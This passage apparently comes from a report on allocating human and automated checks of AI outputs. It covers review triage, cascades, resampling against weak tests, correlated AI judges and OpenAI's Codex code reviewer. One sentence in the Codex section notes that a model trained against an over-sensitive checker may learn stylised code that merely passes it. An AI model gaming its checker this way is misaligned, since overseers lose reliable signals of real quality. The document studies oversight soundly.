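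The formula above ignores that a reviewer who finds an error may also be able to correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings for choosing which 144 of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims to review. They had made half of the answers wrong on purpose. One ranking used only the estimated risk of error. The other multiplied this risk by how easily a reviewer could correct that type of error and by how much harm it would do. Nearly all the answers chosen by each ranking were wrong, but about 102 of those chosen by the second ranking could be corrected from the source, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

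This test had no human reviewers; fixed rules determined which errors were correctable. The main measure also gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer, which is often the obvious choice when nobody can correct it. The second ranking never reached the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and it left more of the harmful errors unreviewed. A team that can withhold answers should give less weight to ease of correction than Park and colleagues do.

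Similar reasoning applies when people check AI predictions to estimate averages. In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 human labels, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) found that spreading the labels evenly left the error measure 36.4% above the best possible value. A method that learned which questions most needed human correction came within 3.4% of it.

### When outputs keep arriving

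Reviewers usually face a queue rather than a fixed batch, so each check delays the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the best policy for sending risky cases to such a queue. As the backlog grows, a case must be riskier before it is worth sending to a person. When the AI becomes less reliable, this risk threshold falls and the queue grows. If cases arrive too fast and the AI is unreliable too often, no policy can keep both errors and waiting times under control. The model assumes managers can see when reliability has changed, but in practice they would probably need random audits to find out.

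Reviewers can also spend less time on each output instead of skipping some entirely. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the best response to congestion is to skip more AI drafts and spend less effort on the rest.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers what happens if the checking load grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a constant amount. Suppose a team receives 100 outputs a week that need checking and can check 200. If the load grows by 10% a month and capacity by 10 checks a month, the load overtakes capacity in month 13. Doubling the initial capacity postpones this only to month 19, while halving the load's growth rate instead postpones it to month 35. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore recommends limiting how many outputs reach the reviewers, as well as hiring more reviewers. The argument is strongest where a person must approve every output. Where a team may accept outputs unchecked,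 excess load narrows the band of outputs it checks, as in the example with 2,000 outputs.

### Escalating to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model answers first. If a confidence score is too low, a larger model writes a new answer instead of just checking the first one. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that FrugalGPT, an early cascade, cut costs by up to 98%, but that savings shrink when the small model often fails, because each failure leads to a full run of the large one.

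Low confidence in the small model's answer is not enough reason to escalate to the large model. Suppose a right answer is worth 100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the large model costs 10. If the small model has a 30% chance of being right, escalating gains 40 when the large model's chance is 80%, but loses 5 when it is 35%. The score should identify questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right.

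*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades of models on five benchmarks, using eight models and nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard then simulated much better confidence scores. When these reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. That gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for all the models, even though these scores predicted the current model's errors just as well. Such scores escalate many questions that the larger models also get wrong.

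Bouchard also shows that when several thresholds are set optimally, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected additional cost is the same at each one. If the ratio were higher at one threshold, the system could gain accuracy at no extra cost by escalating more questions there and fewer elsewhere. A manager can apply the same test when dividing reviewers' hours among several kinds of output.

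Other designs aim for a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) keeps a set of plausible answers and escalates unless exactly one remains. With two models and an error allowance of 5% for each, the final set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies a cascade to models that judge other models' outputs. It calls a stronger judge only when a cheaper one is not confident enough, and it guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. In a follow-up, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a learned confidence score met an 85% agreement target in more runs than earlier scores, and the weaker judges handled most of the evaluations on one dataset.

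### Escalating to a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds a human expert as the last step. A 1-billion-parameter model answers first, an 8-billion-parameter model takes over when confidence is low, and the question goes to the expert when the confidence estimate is too uncertain. On three of four multiple-choice question sets, this arrangement had a lower combined cost of errors, computation and human help than pairing just one of the models with the expert. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the advantage was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

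Their comparison of weak checks helps explain this. When the small model judged its own answers, the cascade was no more cost-effective than choosing between the two models at random. Having the large model judge those answers is much cheaper than having it write a full answer, and it more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of cost on easy science questions. Neither judge helped measurably on the medical questions.

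People can also check a sample to decide whether a whole batch is good enough, for example whether an AI coding tool reaches a required success rate. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge to assess some items and send an item to a person only when the person's answer would add enough evidence to justify its cost. In simulations with different prices for human review, this cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of using only the AI judge or only people. The savings were largest at intermediate prices, because there is little reason to use the AI judge when human review is cheap and little reason to escalate when it is very expensive.

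The largest real test of such triage comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI software sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and scans with high risk to two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced reading work by 44.2%. The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which appear between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. On this measure, the trial supports only the conclusion that the AI arm was no worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports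 that sensitivity was higher with AI support and specificity was the same.

The software also showed the radiologists its findings, so the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of that help. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the reduction in work also depends on where a screening programme sets the threshold. In MASAI, the threshold only determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan. Letting the software clear low-risk scans by itself would save more work, but the programme would need to audit cleared scans at random to find what the software missed.

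## Resampling against incomplete tests: what imperfect checks do to repeated sampling

A coding system often has only a weak check. The model writes a program, and the system returns it if it passes a test suite or tries again if it fails. Unlike the stopping rules described earlier, which treat a score as an output's true worth, this procedure treats a pass as proof that the program is correct. But each new attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

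### Programs that pass the short tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to decide whether a program was actually correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B did this but also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

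The researchers used at least 200 programs per model and task on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. From these they estimated how accurate each model would be if it could resample without limit and return a program that passed the original tests. Weaker models had lower limits, and for many of them the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match it. Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

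A second experiment varied the penalty for returning a wrong program. The system made up to K attempts, with no penalty for the attempts themselves, and stopped at the first program that passed the tests. Returning a correct program scored 1, returning a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and returning nothing scored 0. With a loss of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough loss, it was best to make no attempts. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the best number of attempts is often below 10. But for the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs among those returned rose only slowly with K, so the best K could be much higher when the loss was small. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

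These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are much shorter than most real programming work. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the limit follows from simple arithmetic.

### The ceiling on accuracy

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that resampling returns a correct output. Let p be the chance that an output is correct, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. On each attempt, the output is correct and passes with probability a = tp, and is wrong and passes with probability f(1−p). The total chance of a pass is s = tp + f(1−p).

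The search ends at attempt k with a right output if the first k − 1 outputs fail and the next one is right and passes. That has probability (1−s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

success after N samples = (a/s)(1 − (1−s)ᴺ).

The first factor, a/s, is the precision of the check, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore approaches a/s but cannot exceed it. The formula also holds if the system generates all N outputs and picks at random among those that pass, because this is equivalent to checking the outputs in random order and taking the first that passes.

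The table uses p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.1.

| Samples | Coverage | Right output returned | Wrong output returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first few samples help a lot because the system usually returns nothing after one attempt. Samples beyond the tenth add almost nothing, even though the check makes only one kind of mistake, and only one time in ten.

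Rejecting right outputs also lowers the ceiling. If the check passed only half of them, the ceiling would fall from 0.81 to 0.68, because a larger share of the outputs that passed would be wrong. If a check never passes a wrong output, as with a proof checker, rejecting right ones only makes the search longer. At the error rates GPT-6-astra's checking programs had in the VerifierBench test, the ceiling at p = 0.3 would be 0.84 if those rates were the same on every task.

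One careful reading of the selected output helps here, as it did in the opening section. With B = 100 and L = 400, a reading that costs 20 raises the value of ten free samples from about 5 to about 60.

### Two error rates with the same name

Researchers use "false positives" for two quantities. One is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass. The other is the share of passed outputs that are wrong, which equals 1 minus the precision. The two can move in opposite directions when a team changes its model.

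Iyengar measured the false-accept rate of the original HumanEval tests for 17 models, treating HumanEval+ as the ground truth. This rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose almost in step with model accuracy. The tests are therefore more likely to miss a strong model's mistakes, perhaps because those that remain involve unusual inputs. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they mainly compared the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which was higher for weaker models.

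Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, with the false-accept rates just given. About 12% of the weak model's outputs that pass the tests are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's errors pass twenty times as often, but it makes far fewer of them.

The difference matters when a team upgrades to the strong model. If the team kept using the old false-accept rate of 1.5%, it would expect only about 0.2% of passed outputs to be wrong, a twentieth of the actual share. It should measure the rate again on the new model's outputs. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust, but for checks that give a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at the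 same threshold. When the thresholds were set so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

### Why the best number of attempts is finite

The formula alone does not explain why more free attempts can do harm. If every task is equally difficult, an output that passes on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Another attempt is then worth aB − (s−a)L no matter how many have failed. The system should keep trying until an output passes if this value is positive, and never start if it is negative.

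A finite limit greater than zero makes sense when tasks differ in difficulty and the system can't tell which are hard. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.02, the check passes every right output and 10% of wrong ones, and B = L = 1. The easy tasks soon produce a pass, so the tasks left after several attempts are mostly hard ones, for which most passes are wrong.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a passed output is right | Value added per task | Total value |
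|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 71% | 70% | 0.066 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 86% | 53% | 0.006 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 94% | 38% | −0.014 | 0.300 |

An output is worth using only if its probability of being correct exceeds L/(B+L), which is 50% here. An output that passes on the third attempt is just above this threshold and one that passes on the fourth is below it, so the best limit is three attempts. Without a limit, the total value falls to 0.107.

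Accuracy alone makes more resampling look better. The share of tasks with a right output rises from 47% after three attempts to 55% with no limit on attempts. But the share with a wrong output rises from 16% to 45%, which a benchmark that counts only right answers does not measure. First-attempt precision is also misleading, because 82% of outputs that pass on the first attempt are right, compared with 55% under unlimited resampling.

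Stroebl and colleagues use the same kind of model in an appendix, with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest have p = 0.13. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. The best limit on attempts is three if a wrong program loses 0.7 times what a right one gains, two if the amounts are equal, and one if the loss is twice the gain. The published formula miscalculates the chance of reaching each later attempt because it uses the updated proportions of easy and hard tasks instead of the original ones. The error changes the size of the later attempts' values but not their sign, so the best limits are still correct.

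Real tasks vary in difficulty at least this much. On a sample of 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27%. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve about 96% of them at least once. Iyengar calculates 61% from the actual success rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Knowing which tasks are hard

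If the team in the example could tell the two kinds of task apart, it would resample the easy ones without limit and leave the hard ones alone, for a total value of 0.44 compared with 0.31 for three attempts at every task. This suggests getting information about the tasks before drawing more samples.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested using records of how often a related model had solved the same problems to choose which problem to attempt next. In one test, the small model Pythia-1.4B had an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem, and a perfect check removed each problem once the model had solved it. The model solved 14% of the problems when it took the unsolved ones in turn, and 27% when the records were used to favour the more promising ones. Estimating difficulty from the problem text helped much less, adding at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models.

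The gain shrank sharply when the check passed even a few wrong answers. In a separate set of runs, it was 11.1 percentage points with a perfect check, 6.7 when the check passed 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 when it passed 5%. At the 5% rate, a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes within 16 attempts, and the system then removes the problem from the pool as if it were solved. Taking problems in turn therefore also stops wasting attempts on problems the model can't solve, but only because it accepts wrong answers to them. A check that instead rejected 20% of right answers did not reduce the gain.

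A false-accept rate of 5% is high for this model, which is right on only about 1.3% of attempts. Bae concludes that this kind of reallocation helps only if the false-accept rate is well below the rate of right answers.

### A right answer that nobody can pick out

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew attention to the gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and selection by taking thousands of samples per problem. For some problems, at most 1% of the samples were right, and a selection method had to find them. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98% coverage, but Iyengar reports that its majority-vote accuracy stays near 43%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so extra samples don't help when that answer is wrong.

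Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement among most of the models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

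Models also tend to fail on the same tasks. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. In Iyengar's test, mixing the models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures were independent. Of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of the 175 AI systems submitted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more often for accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Combining the best available models may therefore add less variety than a team expects.

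### When more judges lower precision

The same problem affects AI judges. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Asking more judges about such answers mostly repeats the mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for equally correlated votes, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), gives the same figure for n = 10 and ρ = 0.21. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about 2.2 independent votes on tests of whether one sentence follows from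 another, and was not meaningfully better than its best member.

More judges can even make a check worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true- and false-accept rates of one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k judges. For a task with a given p, precision depends only on the ratio of the false-accept rate to the true-accept rate. The majority therefore has lower precision than one judge exactly when

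Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

A majority vote amplifies the judges' usual verdict, so wrong answers that most judges accept pass more often than they would with a single judge. In an example from Iyengar, 40% of answers are right, and all judges accept the same 90% of these and reject the rest. Each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any given answer in one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance for the other wrong answers. With one judge, 56% of accepted answers are right. With three judges the share is 54%, and it falls toward 50% as more judges are added.

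A rise in the false-accept rate alone doesn't make a vote worse. If each judge in the example had a 0.6 probability of accepting any given right answer, a large vote would accept all the right answers, and precision would rise from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers would pass.

Both patterns occur in real data. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so precision fell, but measured success barely changed, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%. With 64 samples per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to success.

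### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

A team with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between generating answers and checking them. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with a model that writes out a check of each solution, several times if needed. The written checks gave better results for the same number of solutions. But the checks also use compute, and when this was included, Llama-3.1-8B with written checks needed eight times as much compute as with majority voting to get the same results on MATH, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better.

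Written checks were more useful on difficult problems. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, they nearly doubled the success of majority voting but used 256 times as much computing. A model trained to check solutions needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing to perform as well as a model without that training, so improving checks can help more than adding them.

Singhi and colleagues found that, for a total amount of computing C, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution grows as C^0.39. A team with ten times the computing should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

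Iyengar argues against any fixed rule of this kind. His method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which the team knows which outputs are right. It uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the check makes each kind of mistake, and how far errors coincide. It then uses a more general version of the success formula to compare plans, such as drawing more samples, adding a second model or making more judge calls. The table shows by how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best plan in hindsight, on tasks outside the pilot.

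| Approach | MATH, simulated check | CodeContests, real tests | MATH-500, AI judges | GPQA, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | not tested | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| One judge call per answer | not tested | not tested | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Majority of nine judge calls | not tested | not tested | 1.69 | 3.84 |

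The losses of about 12 points on MATH exaggerate the weakness of the fixed rules. They arise at small budgets, where one answer from the strongest model exceeds the whole budget, so the rules return nothing. In practice, anyone using such a rule would switch to a cheaper model. Singhi and colleagues also designed their rule for a single model that checks its own solutions, and Iyengar says his comparison tests only whether it works in other settings. The results with AI judges are more informative. A single judge call was nearly best on MATH-500 but clearly too little on GPQA, and a team would have needed a pilot to learn this.

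SPLIT was also useful on SWE-bench Verified, where an AI check estimated whether each patch was right. With only one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The benchmark scores a wrong patch the same as no patch, so L is zero and rejecting the only patch can never help. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A company that loses money on wrong patches might reasonably reject a low-scoring patch even when it has no other.

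For the pilot, Iyengar usually used 32 samples per task with known answers, taken from public data. The budgets in the comparison do not include the work of labelling them, which could be the largest expense for patches that a developer has to read. The pilot also has to resemble later work. When Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems to predict the results of newer ones, predictions from a small pilot were far too low. The formula also assumes that samples for the same task are independent once its difficulty is known, so near-identical outputs could make large numbers of samples look more useful than they are.

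A system can save samples without much estimation by stopping work on a task once an output passes. If it chooses at random among passing outputs, more samples can't improve the expected result. In simulations based on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, stopping at the first pass reached about the same success as the fixed plan with 5% to 25% less of the budget. Giving the saved attempts to unfinished tasks, and choosing the next model and task again after each failure, raised success by 0.56 percentage points on average.

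### Better tests

The ceiling depends on the check, so a team can raise it by writing better tests. Stroebl and colleagues call for more work on accurate checks. In the example with p = 0.3 and t = 1, reducing the false-accept rate from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 0.81 to 0.98. In the example with easy and hard tasks, halving the false-accept rate to 5% raises the best limit from three attempts to four. At 2%, even a pass on a hard task is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a limit is no longer needed.

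Experiments support this. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B difficult programming tasks and varied how many wrong programs the check rejected. Drawing more samples and discarding those that failed helped mainly when the check was strong. *ACES* (2026) compared ways of using many tests together to choose among candidate programs. When every test had equal weight, going from 20 to 200 candidates reduced accuracy on MBPP from 70.8% to 68.6%. A method that gave more weight to tests that seemed better at separating right programs from wrong ones did best with all 200.

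Resampling can also remain useful when an imperfect check measures something close to what the team wants. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI agents built prediction models, and the model that did best on data the agents had used was then scored on separate data. The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The median AUC was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one, and 0.0136 higher with ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad results, as the 5th percentile rose by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

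Making a check stricter can reduce the number of problems a system solves, because the check also rejects more right answers. Bae set the threshold of a reward model on 173 hard mathematics problems, with an average of two attempts per problem. When the threshold let through 5% of wrong answers, it passed 54% of right ones, and the system solved 12.6% of the problems. Tightening it to let through only 1% of wrong answers cut the share of right answers passed to 15% and the share of problems solved to 3.5%. With a perfect check, the system would have solved 25.6%. The stricter threshold also reduced the share of problems with an accepted wrong answer from 7.2% to 1.5%, so it could still be the better choice when mistakes do serious harm.

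The same arithmetic gives the value of better tests. With B = L = 100 and the mix of easy and hard tasks, halving the false-accept rate from 10% to 5% raises the average value per task from about 31 to about 41, provided the tests still pass every right output. Tests that achieve this are worth writing if they cost less than about 9 per task. The cost of a test suite can be spread over many tasks if it works for all of them, as with one that checks whether a program still does everything it did before a change.

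## OpenAI's automated code reviewer: when a warning is worth a developer's time

A test suite returns a pass or a fail, which a program can act on. Many companies now also use AI models that review code and leave written warnings for developers. Each warning is an AI output that may be wrong, so a developer has to spend time checking whether the bug exists. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI designed with that time in mind.

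The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's family of coding models and tools. It reads pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and comments on possible bugs. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, but OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

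### When to show a warning

The team wants the reviewer to show findings that score well on

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of verifying it, and F the further damage from a false alarm. The finding is worth showing when pS − V − (1−p)F is positive, which simplifies to

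p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a correct warning saves 60 minutes, verifying any warning takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The break-even probability is 15/65, or about 0.23. If false alarms wasted no extra time, the break-even probability would be V/S, which is the opening section's lower limit for checking, c/B. The formula has no upper limit because it assumes the developer verifies every warning.

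| Time saved by a correct warning | Break-even p, 10 minutes to verify | Break-even p, 60 minutes to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 0.88 | never worth showing |
| 60 minutes | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 600 minutes | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A warning about possible data loss can therefore be worth showing even if it is probably wrong. A warning that is certainly right may still be too minor to show, and Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

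Some verifications can realistically take an hour. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described several comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour of digging showed that Codex was right. A developer with less patience would have dismissed them. If developers wrongly dismiss 30% of correct warnings, the break-even probability in the first example rises from 0.23 to 0.32, because they spend time on those warnings without saving any.

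OpenAI has not published values for S, V or F. Trębacz and colleagues call their chosen balance an opinionated guess, and they let developers change it with written instructions for all or part of a repository.

### Fewer warnings, more of them right

A reviewer's precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and its recall is the share of bugs it finds. OpenAI can trade one for the other by prompting the reviewer for only the most critical and certain problems or for as many findings as possible.

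In this example, 20 of 200 pull requests contain one bug each, and the reviewer leaves at most one comment per pull request. The values are in minutes, and the column for developers uses the earlier figures (60, 10 and 5).

| Setting | Right warnings | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Value to developers | Value in training | Bugs among uncommented pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
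| Strict | 10 | 5 | 67% | 50% | 425 | 595 | 5.4% |
| Medium | 14 | 21 | 40% | 70% | 385 | 819 | 3.6% |
| Lenient | 17 | 68 | 20% | 85% | −170 | 952 | 2.6% |

The strict setting is best for developers, although it misses half the bugs. Moving from strict to medium adds 20 warnings, of which only 4 are right. That is a precision of 20%, below the break-even probability of 23%, even though the medium setting's overall precision is 40%. A team considering a looser setting should therefore look at the precision of the additional warnings, not the average.

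OpenAI accepts lower recall mainly because developers stop using a slow or noisy tool and then miss its correct warnings too. The formula scores each warning separately, so it accounts for this only if F includes the loss of attention to later warnings.

In training, a similar checker grades code that a model writes, and no developer reads its findings. The training column sets V to zero and F to one minute, which makes the lenient setting the best. Missed errors also do more harm in training, because the model learns from whatever the checker rewards. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept an over-sensitive checker in training, where it can also use extra information about the task. False alarms can still do harm, since a model that learns to pass such a checker may write overly cautious or stylised code. For this reason, the team treats grading code in training and reviewing it for developers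 as separate jobs.

### How often developers act on the warnings

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote without human help. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests that people wrote. As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. If it commented once on 36% of them and each comment took 10 minutes to verify, developers would spend 6,000 hours a day on verification.

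If 46% of the warnings are correct and the other costs stay the same, the reviewer is worth using when a correct warning saves at least 28 minutes on average. But the share of warnings that lead to a change is only a rough guide to precision, since a developer may ignore a correct warning or let Codex fix a bug that doesn't exist. The share also doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed.

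These are OpenAI's figures for its own product. An outside study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python repositories. Developers marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. But 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18.1% of Copilot's, so Codex's lower rate doesn't make it the worst reviewer. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

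The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own, but a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. The paper gives December 2023 as the cut-off for the pull requests, which must be a mistake because Codex's reviewer did not exist then. It is therefore unclear what period the figures cover.

An unresolved comment may still be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. The best predictor of acceptance was a ready-made code change in the comment, perhaps because it reduces the work of checking and fixing. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments.

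Other measurements are less favourable to AI reviewers. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. In their own data on pull requests by coding agents, projects merged 68.4% when only people had commented and 45.2% when only bots had. They infer that bots can't replace human reviewers, but the gap may arise because people choose to comment on the more promising pull requests. Rejection is also a poor measure of quality, as *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

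False alarms remain a problem for recent models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve models on correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose one design in ten is buggy and a model catches 97% of those. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 84% of its warnings are right. At 59%, only 15% are right, which is below the break-even probability in the example.

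### Is checking cheaper than generating?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it. Writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen hypotheses and tests. One failing case is enough. (Showing that a change has no bugs is much harder, and the argument doesn't cover it.)

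Researchers collected bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They then gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computation and counted how many of these bugs it found again. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to generate the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. More computation mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. But as computation decreased, recall fell faster on code that Codex had written than on code that people had written.

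The test counts only known bugs. If the reviewer found a new problem when given more time, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was real without asking a person. A similar model had already found the known bugs, so they are probably easier than average. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs, of which the earlier reviewer found 50. If the new reviewer finds 45 of those and 10 of the others, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 55%.

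*Broken by Default* (2026) gives some independent support. The researchers took 89 programs with security flaws that a formal solver had confirmed, and asked the model that had written each program to review it. The models identified 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they could often find flaws that they had failed to avoid. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%.

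### Human review as the volume grows

Code review can still be expensive when the automated checks are cheap, because someone has to verify warnings and approve changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no significant effect on the number of completed work items, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a November update extends the data to August 2026 and again supports this conclusion.

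Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, said in an early account of the same study that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Both findings can be true if reviewers catch the additional problems before release, but maintaining that quality then takes some of their time.

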